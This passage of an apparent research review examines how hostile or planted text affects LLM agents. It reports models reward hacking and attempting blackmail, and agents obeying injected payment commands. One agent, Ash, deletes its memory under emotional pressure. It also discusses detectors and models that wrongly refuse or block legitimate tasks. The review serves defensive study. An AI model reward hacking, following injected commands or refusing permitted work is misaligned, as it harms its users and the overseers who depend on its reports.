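The "desperate" and "frustrated" vectors became more active as the model kept failing at a task, in some cases before reward hacking. In one example, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose through the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose later, as the model presented a final proof that was wrong.

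Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these findings are hard to reconcile if emotions drive the behaviour. Peiris suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or a clear way forward. Emotion vectors would pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. A model that has run out of options would look "desperate", and one that has found any way forward, even a wrong one, would look "satisfied". Steering with personality traits like "perfectionist", which aren't emotions, reduced destructive actions, as steering with "paranoia" did. Peiris takes this to mean that both make the model represent its situation as one that calls for care.

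The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because negative emotions need not all have the same effect. In the blackmail experiment, adding "desperate" increased misbehaviour, but so did reducing "nervous". Nervousness may make a model cautious while desperation makes it take risks. Frustration is harder to explain this way, since it reduced destructive actions in one analysis and sometimes came before cheating in the other. But frustration and cheating were only correlated, and repeated failure could cause both. Peiris also objects that a theory with a separate effect for every emotion is hard to disprove.

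Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in other episodes from the system card, in which the model concealed what it was doing. The card reports other measurements for those episodes, but not the emotion vectors. If the vectors were inactive during the concealment, something other than these emotions would have to explain it.

The two theories make different predictions about hostile text. If Peiris is right, a bare insult should have little effect, because it doesn't change the agent's situation. A threat with a deadline might have more, because it seems to leave the agent fewer options. If emotions themselves drive behaviour, an insult could make the agent either more reckless or more careful.

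### Measurements while an agent works

A few measurements come from models using tools. The system card describes a session in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question. The tool returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" vector peaked after the first commands failed, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model redrafted its apology. The tool results were empty, so their tone can't have caused these changes, and tool failures may affect these vectors more than insults do.

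Anthropic's blackmail experiment more closely resembles an attack by hostile email, because the model read the executive's desperate pleas in emails. But the emails also gave the model a motive and the means for blackmail, and the researchers did not test a version that presented the same facts calmly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the desperate wording contributed to the blackmail.

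*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar emotion vectors, from Llama 3.1 8B, to score the emotional content of messages that agents in groups sent one another. The scores do not measure how a working agent's activity changes after it reads a hostile message.

None of these measurements compares an insulting tool result with a neutral one. Researchers could do this with an open model and the supplier's email. They would measure the activation of the "angry", "afraid" and "desperate" vectors at three points: as the agent reads the insulting version or its matched control, just before it enters the date, and after it has opened a polite email from someone else. The last two readings would show how much of the reaction remains as the agent continues its work.

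The researchers could then steer the agent by the difference they had measured, rather than by an amount chosen for its visible effects. If this caused no additional errors, the attack probably would not work through these vectors. The insult might still cause errors in some other way, so the researchers would also need to count the agent's errors after it reads the emails themselves.

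## Observations of the open web and of deployed agents

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a large search of live web pages for planted text, which found almost nothing but commands because the researchers searched only for commands. They took 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches and kept only those that functioned as instructions to an AI system. This left 12,075 planted commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two search services for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

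In 99% of these cases, the text was meant to replace the agent's task with another. None of the researchers' categories consists of insults or threats alone. But an abusive page without a command would not have matched the search phrases, so the study can't show whether anyone plants such pages.

### What people plant, and why

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each command from its wording. Some commands have more than one purpose.

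| Apparent purpose | Planted commands |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Restrict the use of content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Well over half of the commands try to degrade an agent's output, mostly by asking for junk such as random numbers. Hostile text is also more likely to disrupt an agent than to steer it. The people who want to disrupt agents are mostly site operators, who wrote 81% of the commands in the web archive. Visitors, such as strangers writing in comment sections, wrote 2%. However, the archive underrepresents pages that require a login, where strangers probably write more of the text.

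The researchers tested 100 of the commands on 13 models, which were asked to summarize the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted command in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 8% of runs when software had first converted the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. In another 654 runs, the model produced no usable summary, mainly because the page's code was too long for it. The researchers did not check whether the planted text made the remaining summaries worse.

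Site owners may not know how poorly their commands work. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had a planted command in that copy. The practice seems to be growing. Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious commands in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Searching for hostile text would be much harder than searching for planted commands, which share a small set of phrases. Of the planted commands that Khodayari and colleagues found, 95% came from 54 templates. Abuse has no such shared wording, and even a perfect detector of it would mostly find people who are angry with each other. An angry review planted to disrupt agents may look exactly like one from a disappointed customer.

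### Two live scams

Criminals have begun to target agents that can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns in which scammers filled their pages with keywords to raise them in search results and hid text from human visitors.

The first site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text told agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a test environment with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the $3 requested, so they are not evidence that agents paid.

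The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included text instructing agents to treat it as the authoritative source. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, no model accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

Both campaigns combined false claims with commands, and neither relied on hostile language. The first presented the payment as a routine step. A calm tone suits this kind of scam because the scammer needs the agent to keep working until it has paid, and abusive text might make it stop.

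### Moltbook as a natural experiment

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), these agents typically run on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. The agent therefore receives posts as retrieved content, but it can also reply to them.

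Deployed agents encounter a lot of emotional text that no experimenter chose. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from 27 January to 6 May 2026. A classifier called Twitter-RoBERTa labelled each one negative, neutral or positive. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 test items, and the next best classifier of the four tested agreed on 62%. "Negative" is broader than hostile, and could include a sad story or a complaint about a software bug.

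The table shows how agents replied to each kind of text. The last row shows the replies to expect after negative text if agents ignored its sentiment, which the researchers estimated by randomly shuffling the labels of the replies.

| Text that the agent answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
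| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with reply labels shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

In the study by Ben Chaabane and colleagues, some negativity carried over from the text agents read into their replies, although most replies to negative text were not negative. The share of negative replies was ten percentage points higher after negative text than in the shuffled data, and the share of positive replies was lower by about as much. The researchers conclude that agents mostly neutralize negativity, but neutral replies were no more common after negative text than after neutral text or in the shuffled data.

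The effect should fade quickly along a chain of replies. If each reply depended only on the text it answered, the chance of a negative reply two steps after a negative post would be

0.297 × 0.297 + 0.534 × 0.174 + 0.170 × 0.113 ≈ 0.20

The three terms cover the cases where the reply in between was negative, neutral or positive. After a neutral post, the same calculation gives 0.18. The gap falls from 12 points at the first reply to 2 points at the second.

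This is a projection, because the researchers did not report separate figures for chains that began with a negative post. Across all chains, 61% of later replies were neutral, compared with 53% of first replies. The positive share fell, while the negative share stayed at about 20%. Negativity also did not appear to build up from day to day, since the average sentiment of posts predicted the sentiment of the next day's comments no better than it predicted the sentiment of the same day's comments.

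#### Do negative posts attract more attention?

Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. If agents are more likely to respond to negative text, abuse could waste their time even when it doesn't change their tone.

Spam might explain part of the difference, though. Automated campaigns flooded Moltbook with posts that may have been mostly neutral and attracted few replies, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. Ben chaabane and colleagues' data are also incomplete. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days alone, more than four times as many as Ben chaabane and colleagues had for 100 days. If the smaller archive captured comments more fully for some kinds of post than for others, the ratio could be wrong.

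The comparison with people is even weaker, because Ben chaabane and colleagues did not analyse matching human conversations. They rely on earlier research, which found that negative posts attract attention on human networks and can provoke more negativity. Moltbook conversations are also unusually shallow, so quarrels have little chance to escalate. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 86% of conversations no reply received a reply.

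#### How much hostility agents meet

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from 28 January to 13 February 2026. The model labelled 3.7% of posts as toxic (insults, harassment or hate speech), 12.9% as manipulative (including appeals to fear and demands for obedience) and 1.5% as malicious (such as attempts to steal passwords). Each post received only the most serious label that applied, so the toxic share excludes insulting posts that were also manipulative and understates how much of the text was hostile. The manipulative share may be too high, because human reviewers disagreed with the model's labels most often in that category.

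These figures are shares of posts, and nobody measured which posts each agent read. For example, an agent that read 20 random posts at each half-hourly check would see at least one toxic post in 53% of checks (1 − 0.963²⁰). Real feeds are ranked, and spam campaigns could produce thousands of posts within minutes, so actual exposure could be much higher or lower.

#### What Moltbook can't show

Agents choose which posts to answer, so those that reply to negative posts may differ from the rest. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of replies to negative text that were also negative fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. The most active agents may produce much of the apparent contagion.

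People also write the files that give agents their personalities, and can post through agents' accounts. 10a Labs cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence. The platform's instructions also affect what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. An agent that replies blandly to an insult may only be working through its checklist.

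The sentiment of an agent's reply does not show how well it does its tasks, since an agent might answer an insult calmly and then make a mistake in its owner's work. OpenClaw's regular checks run in the agent's main session by default, so hostile posts could still be in its context when the owner next gives it a task. Comparing how well agents do their owners' tasks after reading hostile and ordinary feeds would test whether the hostility does harm, but the Moltbook studies contain no record of those tasks.

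### A simulated crowd in which alarm spread

In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated agents moving through a virtual space where they could see one another's faces and gestures and hear screams or laughter. Every few seconds, a language model judged how each agent should feel and behave. Alarm spread in a wave from the first frightened agents, and part of the crowd remained alarmed.

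The design made lasting emotion much more likely than it is on Moltbook. The software stored each agent's mood as numbers, showed them to the model at the next judgment and updated them halfway toward the value the model chose:

new mood = 0.5 × old mood + 0.5 × chosen mood

On a scale from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), an agent at 0.4 whose model repeatedly output −0.8 would move halfway to that value each time, reaching −0.2, then −0.5, then −0.65. An agent that sorts email has no stored mood like this unless a developer adds one. Durupinar also gave each agent a personality, and the mix of personalities affected whether an ambiguous alarm caused panic and whether agents responded to a provocation with anger or fear. The results also varied with the language model.

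A scream in a crowd also suggests danger nearby, so agents that flee may be responding to that information and not to the emotion. The simulation shows that agents can pass alarm to one another when their software gives them moods, but it is weak evidence that an insult would disrupt an agent at work.

### An agent that gave in to guilt

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) document a case in which emotional pressure changed an agent's actions. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks with email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. They published full logs of the Discord conversations.

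Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5, had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, told Ash in a public channel that he was extremely upset, then rejected each remedy as inadequate.

| Demand | What Ash did |
|---|---|
| Show the full document | Showed it |
| Delete all the researchers' names from memory | Deleted the names, email addresses and research descriptions |
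| Reveal the memory file | Refused to show the whole file, but showed what it had removed |
| Delete the whole memory file | Agreed, then refused |
| Leave the server | Agreed, and told other users that it would no longer respond |

Alex later offered to forgive Ash if it deleted the whole file, but Ash refused again. Ash spent more than an hour promising to leave, but agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it to.

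Shapira and colleagues describe the outcome as a self-imposed denial of service. Their detailed account is less clear-cut. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering whenever someone new addressed it. Ash did lose stored information, though, and the loss went well beyond correcting the public document.

All of the pressure reached Ash through conversation, so Alex could see each reply and adjust his next demand. Someone who writes a web page or a single email can't do this. Alex combined an emotional tone with a true accusation and explicit demands. Shapira and colleagues think the pressure worked because Ash really had done something wrong, and they contrast it with another case where the agents recognized an attempt at manipulation and resisted it. Nobody tried the same demands in a calm tone, so we can't tell from this case how much the guilt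 contributed.

Other failures in the study required no abuse, which suggests that calm requests might have been enough. A researcher who owned neither agent asked Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In a separate test, a researcher disabled an email server by sending about ten messages with large attachments. In a dispute over confidential information, one agent disabled its own email program because it had no tool for deleting a message.

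### Failures that nobody reports

People notice incidents like these because they have visible effects, such as a payment or a missing file. If hostile or emotional text leads an agent to give a wrong delivery date, the error looks like any other mistake. Public reports will therefore contain more cases of redirection and dramatic breakdown than of slightly worse work, regardless of which is more common.

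In the earlier invented example of an agent that handles 2,000 emails a day, 1% of them abusive, abuse raises the error rate on those emails from 5% to 8%. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.03%, which nobody would notice. The company would have to label emails by tone, check the result of each one and collect about 640 abusive emails to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take 32 days.

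Even a clear difference in those records would not prove that abuse caused the errors. Suppliers tend to get angry about orders that have already gone wrong, and an order with two changed dates and a disputed invoice is harder to process whatever the supplier's tone.

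## Tests of defences

A company might want to protect an agent from abusive email even if it can't trace the agent's mistakes to that email. Most tests of defences use planted commands, and some use false claims. None uses text more hostile than sarcasm.

### Detectors that look for commands

An injection detector reads each retrieved item before the agent does and flags anything that looks like a command to a model. Zendel and colleagues ran their planted travel reviews through two detectors that companies already use. One let through all the reviews alleging a safety hazard and about half of the planted commands. The stricter one let through roughly three-quarters of the hazard reviews and a sixth of the commands. They then estimated how often each attack would succeed behind a detector:

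success behind the detector = success without it × share of texts let through

For the stricter detector, this gives about 66% × 0.16 ≈ 11% for commands and 60% × 0.78 ≈ 47% for hazard reviews. Hazard reviews were more than four times as effective as commands with this detector in place, although commands were slightly more effective without a detector.

The formula assumes that the texts a detector misses are as persuasive as the ones it catches. It may also overstate the detector's benefit when an attacker plants several reviews on a page. In one of the travel tests, four planted reviews worked nearly as well as 32, so removing a fifth of the planted reviews might barely weaken the attack.

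Both detectors let through every review that accused a company of misconduct. They would probably let through an insulting email too, since it also contains no command. The stricter detector wrongly flagged 8% of genuine reviews.

If an agent stops whenever a detector flags something, false alarms prevent it from completing legitimate tasks. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested such a detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email and booking travel. With no attack present, the detector reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69% to 7%.

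### Sanitizers that delete instructions

Das and colleagues' sanitizer, CommandSans, removes instructions meant for an AI instead of blocking the whole text. A small model identifies the tokens that belong to such instructions, and the software deletes them and passes on the rest, including instructions to human readers. On AgentDojo, the version trained partly on malicious examples cut the success rate of a standard attack on GPT-4o from 34.7% to 3.5%, and the agent completed at least as many of its own tasks as before.

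Expert attackers also tried to beat CommandSans by sending an email to an agent. They knew how the system worked and could see which words it deleted. Some got commands through by breaking up words with punctuation, a weakness that Das and colleagues later fixed with more training. Only one of 360 attempts succeeded by rephrasing the command as a compliance rule, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably catch such rephrasing. But the attackers had to make the agent send a particular email, which is hard to do without something close to a command, so the result is little evidence of how hard it is to make an agent careless.

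Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a larger model to copy the retrieved text without any injected instructions. The filter also reads the user's request, because harmless text often contains instructions, such as a to-do list in an email. An early version without access to the request stopped every AgentDojo attack but also deleted harmless instructions.

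The finished filter cut the success rate of the two strongest standard attacks on GPT-4o from about 42% to 0.2% or less. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.4% of its tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. The filter did much worse when the attacker used another model to keep revising the planted text. That attack succeeded 83% of the time with the filter and 100% without it.

Neither sanitizer is likely to remove an insult. CommandSans looks only for instructions. DataFilter is prompted to keep only relevant content, which could lead it to remove abuse, but it was trained to copy injection-free text unchanged. Of the four versions of the supplier's email, the sanitizers will probably change only the commanding one, by removing its request to approve an invoice.

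Other sanitizers also focus on instructions. *PISanitizer* (2025) looks for them in very long texts. *VIGIL* (2026) cleans the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does, deleting recommendations, prohibitions and words such as "must", so it could also delete a genuine warning never to use a tool on live data.

### Rewriting the tone

A direct defence against emotional tone would remove the emotion from a text and keep its facts. Reichman and colleagues tested two remedies on their sarcastic passages. The first was an "intent prompt", which tells the model to consider what each passage implies as well as what it literally states, with a separate classifier to mark the passages that look sarcastic. The second was a translation model that rewrites each passage in a neutral tone before the answering model reads it. This was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 10,000 sentences, each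 written in ten tones.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with reading the same sarcastic passages without a remedy. The columns for the translation model also include the intent prompt.

| Model | Facts kept: prompt | Facts kept: prompt and translation | Some facts false: prompt | Some facts false: prompt and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.5 | +5.3 | +5.8 | +4.2 |
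| Llama 2 70B | −2.5 | +3.4 | −2.0 | +1.9 |
| Mistral 8B | +0.1 | −0.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Mistral Large | −0.2 | −1.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

When the passages kept their facts, the prompt made little difference on average. Adding translation helped both Llama models and slightly hurt both Mistral models. But the gain for Llama 2 7B can't come mainly from removing sarcasm, because sarcasm had lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The prompt and translation together also raised its accuracy on the original, neutral passages by 2.5 points. Rewriting may make passages easier for a weak model to read, or the rewriting models may have added facts from their training data.

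Human raters gave the neutral rewrites 3.85 out of 5 for conveying a neutral tone. The raters also compared how the translation model handled facts before and after training. They preferred the trained version for most emotions, but this comparison doesn't measure how many names, dates and numbers survive a rewrite.

#### What rewriting costs

In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) measured the drawbacks of rewriting on 122 real documents, including company filings, regulations and medical abstracts. Each contained planted text that expressed the attacker's aim in professional language. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

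| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 112 |
| Plain paraphrase | 30 | 101 |
| PARSE | 19 | 106 |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 23 | 79 |
| Repeating the task after the document | 23 | 111 |

Paraphrasing the documents led to 11 fewer completed tasks and prevented almost no attacks. In Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents, the same defence had reduced attacks by 55–84%. PARSE is a more careful method that lists the facts in a document, rewrites the sentences that look like commands and checks that every listed fact is still there. If any are missing, it tries once more.

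PARSE reduced the number of completed tasks by only six. The fact check may not be the only reason the loss was so small, because PARSE also used a stronger model for rewriting. It sent 59% of the documents to plain paraphrasing because they contained little directive language. PARSE reduced attacks more than any other defence in the study, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after Pai corrected for the number of comparisons.

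A check for contradictions can miss facts that a tone rewriter leaves out. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that makes emotionally intense text milder for human readers. The paper measures how often the rewritten text contradicts the original. If a rewrite of the supplier's email left out the new delivery date, this check would miss the error because the omission wouldn't contradict the original. PARSE's check would catch it if the date was on the list of facts.

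A general-purpose model may also add emotion to text it rewrites. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models revising human essays used more emotional language than the original writers, particularly words associated with positivity and trust. The task wasn't to neutralize abuse, but a rewriter with the same tendency could make a furious supplier's message sound friendly.

#### The insulting email after a rewrite

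A good rewrite would turn the insulting email into the neutral one, which contains everything the agent needs to update the order system.

But the buyer also asked the agent to flag anything that needs a person's attention. After the rewrite, the agent can't tell which supplier is furious. If that supplier is about to stop doing business with the company, the buyer may find out too late.

The rewritten email would still make the false accusation about unpaid invoices, and the calmer language might make it more believable. The rewrite should also keep a threat to stop deliveries, but a careless rewriter might turn the threat into an expression of concern.

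A developer could reduce these losses by attaching a label such as "original tone: abusive" and keeping the original email for the buyer. The agent could then flag the message without reading the insults. But the label might change how the agent treats the supplier, so it would need its own test.

### Toxicity filters

A toxicity filter scores text for abuse and blocks or removes text that scores too high. It is one of the few defences that should recognize an insult. The closest evidence on its drawbacks comes from Llama Guard 4, which screens for a broader range of unsafe content. In Pai's test, it prevented eight attacks, but 33 fewer tasks were completed, which Pai attributes to refusals of legitimate professional material. None of the documents was chosen for being abusive, so the test shows the effect of false alarms but not how well such a filter catches abuse.

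Even a perfect filter can do more harm than good. In the invented inbox, 20 of the 2,000 daily emails are abusive and cause an average of 0.6 extra errors a day. Deleting them would hide 20 messages a day from the agent to prevent less than one error. If the filter also wrongly flagged 1% of the other emails, about 20 more would be lost.

Abusive text may also be the evidence an agent needs. Complaints often contain insults, reports of harassment quote the abuse they describe, and a company's security staff need to see threats of violence. Sending flagged messages to a person would preserve this evidence, but in the invented inbox someone would have to read about 40 messages a day.

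### Changing how the agent weighs text

Other defences leave the retrieved text unchanged and tell the agent how to use it. The simplest repeats the user's request after each piece of retrieved text. In Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, a strong command attack reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 81% to 47%. Repeating the request raised it to 68%, though attacks still succeeded 22% of the time. It did not lower the completion rate when there was no attack. Repeating the request might also help against insults, because it restates the task whatever the distraction was.

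#### Requiring corroboration

Zendel and colleagues added a rule to the agent's instructions. The agent must treat a safety allegation as unverified if it appears in a small minority of sources or the accounts making it closely resemble one another. It may mention the allegation but can't reject a company over it without independent support.

The test of the rule covered 450 answers from three models and three travel services. Hazard reviews succeeded 68.4% of the time without the rule and 3.6% with it. The models still mentioned the alleged hazard in 98.4% of their answers, but the share of answers that ruled out a genuine company fell from 90.9% to 4.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained the most vulnerable model, with attacks succeeding 8.7% of the time.

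The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the rule. They could respond by using more accounts, more websites and more varied wording. Chen and colleagues' search agents were much easier to mislead with several seemingly independent pages. The rule also delays action on a genuine warning from one person. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how often this delay would leave a customer with a dangerous company.

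A similar rule could make the agent check the company's payment records before it acts on the accusing email and puts the supplier's account on hold. The rule would not help with the insulting email, which makes no accusation to check. Developers could also tell the agent not to treat a message's intensity as evidence, but the effect would depend on whether insults work by persuading the agent or by distracting it.

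#### Fact-checks and source warnings

Schlichtkrull argues that agents should check claims as journalists do, by looking for other evidence and investigating the source. To test this, he gave 19 models a sentence refuting a misleading document, a critical description of its source, or both. On average, the models included 88% of the misleading documents in their summaries when given neither, 39% with the refutation, 15% with the source description and 5% with both.

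These figures show how a model responds to a correct fact-check written by someone else. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims. If a failed check helped the agent no more than having no check, the agent would include roughly 57% of the documents, not 39%. Insults also contain no factual claim to check.

#### Verification prompts and reliability labels

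Yang and colleagues, who altered the results of agents' tools, tested three additional instructions with six models. One told the agent to compare each result with what it already knew, another to verify conflicting results by using tools again, and a third to tell the user about conflicts. The table shows how often the false results appeared in the final answer.

| Instruction | Web search | Document summaries | Arithmetic |
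|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing search results with prior knowledge helped most overall, but it also made agents doubt correct information. When the results were accurate, it lowered their accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction to verify did not have this effect.

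Labelling the search results by reliability had a similarly small effect. Models repeated the false answer 70.3% of the time when the label was "Low", compared with 74.9% when it was "High". The retraining method that most consistently reduced this repetition lowered the rate by at most 4.7 points, and it also made models slightly less accurate when the search results were correct.

These effects are far smaller than that of the corroboration rule, partly because the tasks differ. A model reading travel reviews could find many genuine ones on the same page. Yang and colleagues wrote one fixed false answer into the search results for each question, so searching again for better evidence probably helped little, which limits how useful an instruction to be sceptical can be.

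### Steering a model away from refusal

If hostile text makes a model refuse, a developer could use activation steering to push it towards answering. Maskey and colleagues tested one such method, SafeRAG-Steering, on their RAGREFUSE benchmark. They shifted the model's activations at one layer in the direction from their average when it wrongly refused harmless questions to their average when it answered them. Unnecessary refusals fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen1.5 7B. The real improvement may be smaller, because they chose the layer and steering strength using part of the test set.

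They also report no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering, although they conclude that the method preserves justified refusals. In the earlier example, raising the refusal threshold from 10 to 14 would let the model answer the question about storing chemicals even after an alarming passage, but it would also let the model answer the request for bomb instructions. Steering might avoid this problem if the model represents mistaken and justified refusals differently, and the missing refusal rate would help show whether steering does avoid it.

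The method could help against a threatening email that makes an agent stop work. It wouldn't correct a wrong date, because it changes whether the model answers, not how carefully the model reads.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can also assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict the agent's permissions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the possible damage depends on what an agent can do, and that a warning in its prompt does not remove any of those abilities.

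Wang and colleagues tested a simple defence in which the agent selects the tools it needs before reading any untrusted text and can't use others. The two strongest standard attacks then succeeded 6–7% of the time instead of 42%. Some attacks probably still worked because they needed only tools that the task required. When there was no attack, the restriction reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 81% to 68%, because an agent can't always predict which tools it will need.

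The buyer's agent needs to read email, change delivery dates and write a summary. If it has no tool for approving invoices, the commanding email can't make it approve one. But it needs the tool for changing delivery dates, so restricting its tools wouldn't stop it from entering 4 May instead of 14 May in response to the insulting email. The company could require a person to approve any change of more than two weeks, which would limit the size of an error but not prevent this one. Permissions also can't stop the agent from leaving the delay out of its summary.

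### Which combinations researchers have tested

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies in this section tried the defence against that part of a text.

| Defence | Tone | Claim | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Untested | Tested: misses most or all false claims | Tested: helps, but can stop harmless work |
| Instruction-deleting sanitizer | Untested | Untested | Tested: works well, but the strongest adaptive attack beat DataFilter |
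| PARSE | Untested | Untested | Tested: fewer attacks, but weak evidence |
| Tone translation with intent prompt | Tested on sarcasm only: mixed results | Tested on false sarcastic text: small gains | Untested |
| Safety or toxicity filter | Untested | Untested | Tested: some help at a high cost |
| Repeating the user's request | Untested | Untested | Tested: partial help at little cost |
| Corroboration requirement | Untested | Tested: works well if the attacker doesn't adapt | Untested |
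| Fact-checks and source warnings | Untested | Tested: work well when correct | Untested |
| Verification prompts and reliability labels | Untested | Tested: small gains | Untested |
| Steering against refusal | Untested: the passages varied in subject, not tone | Untested | Untested |
| Permission limits | Untested | Untested | Tested: large reduction, with fewer tasks completed |
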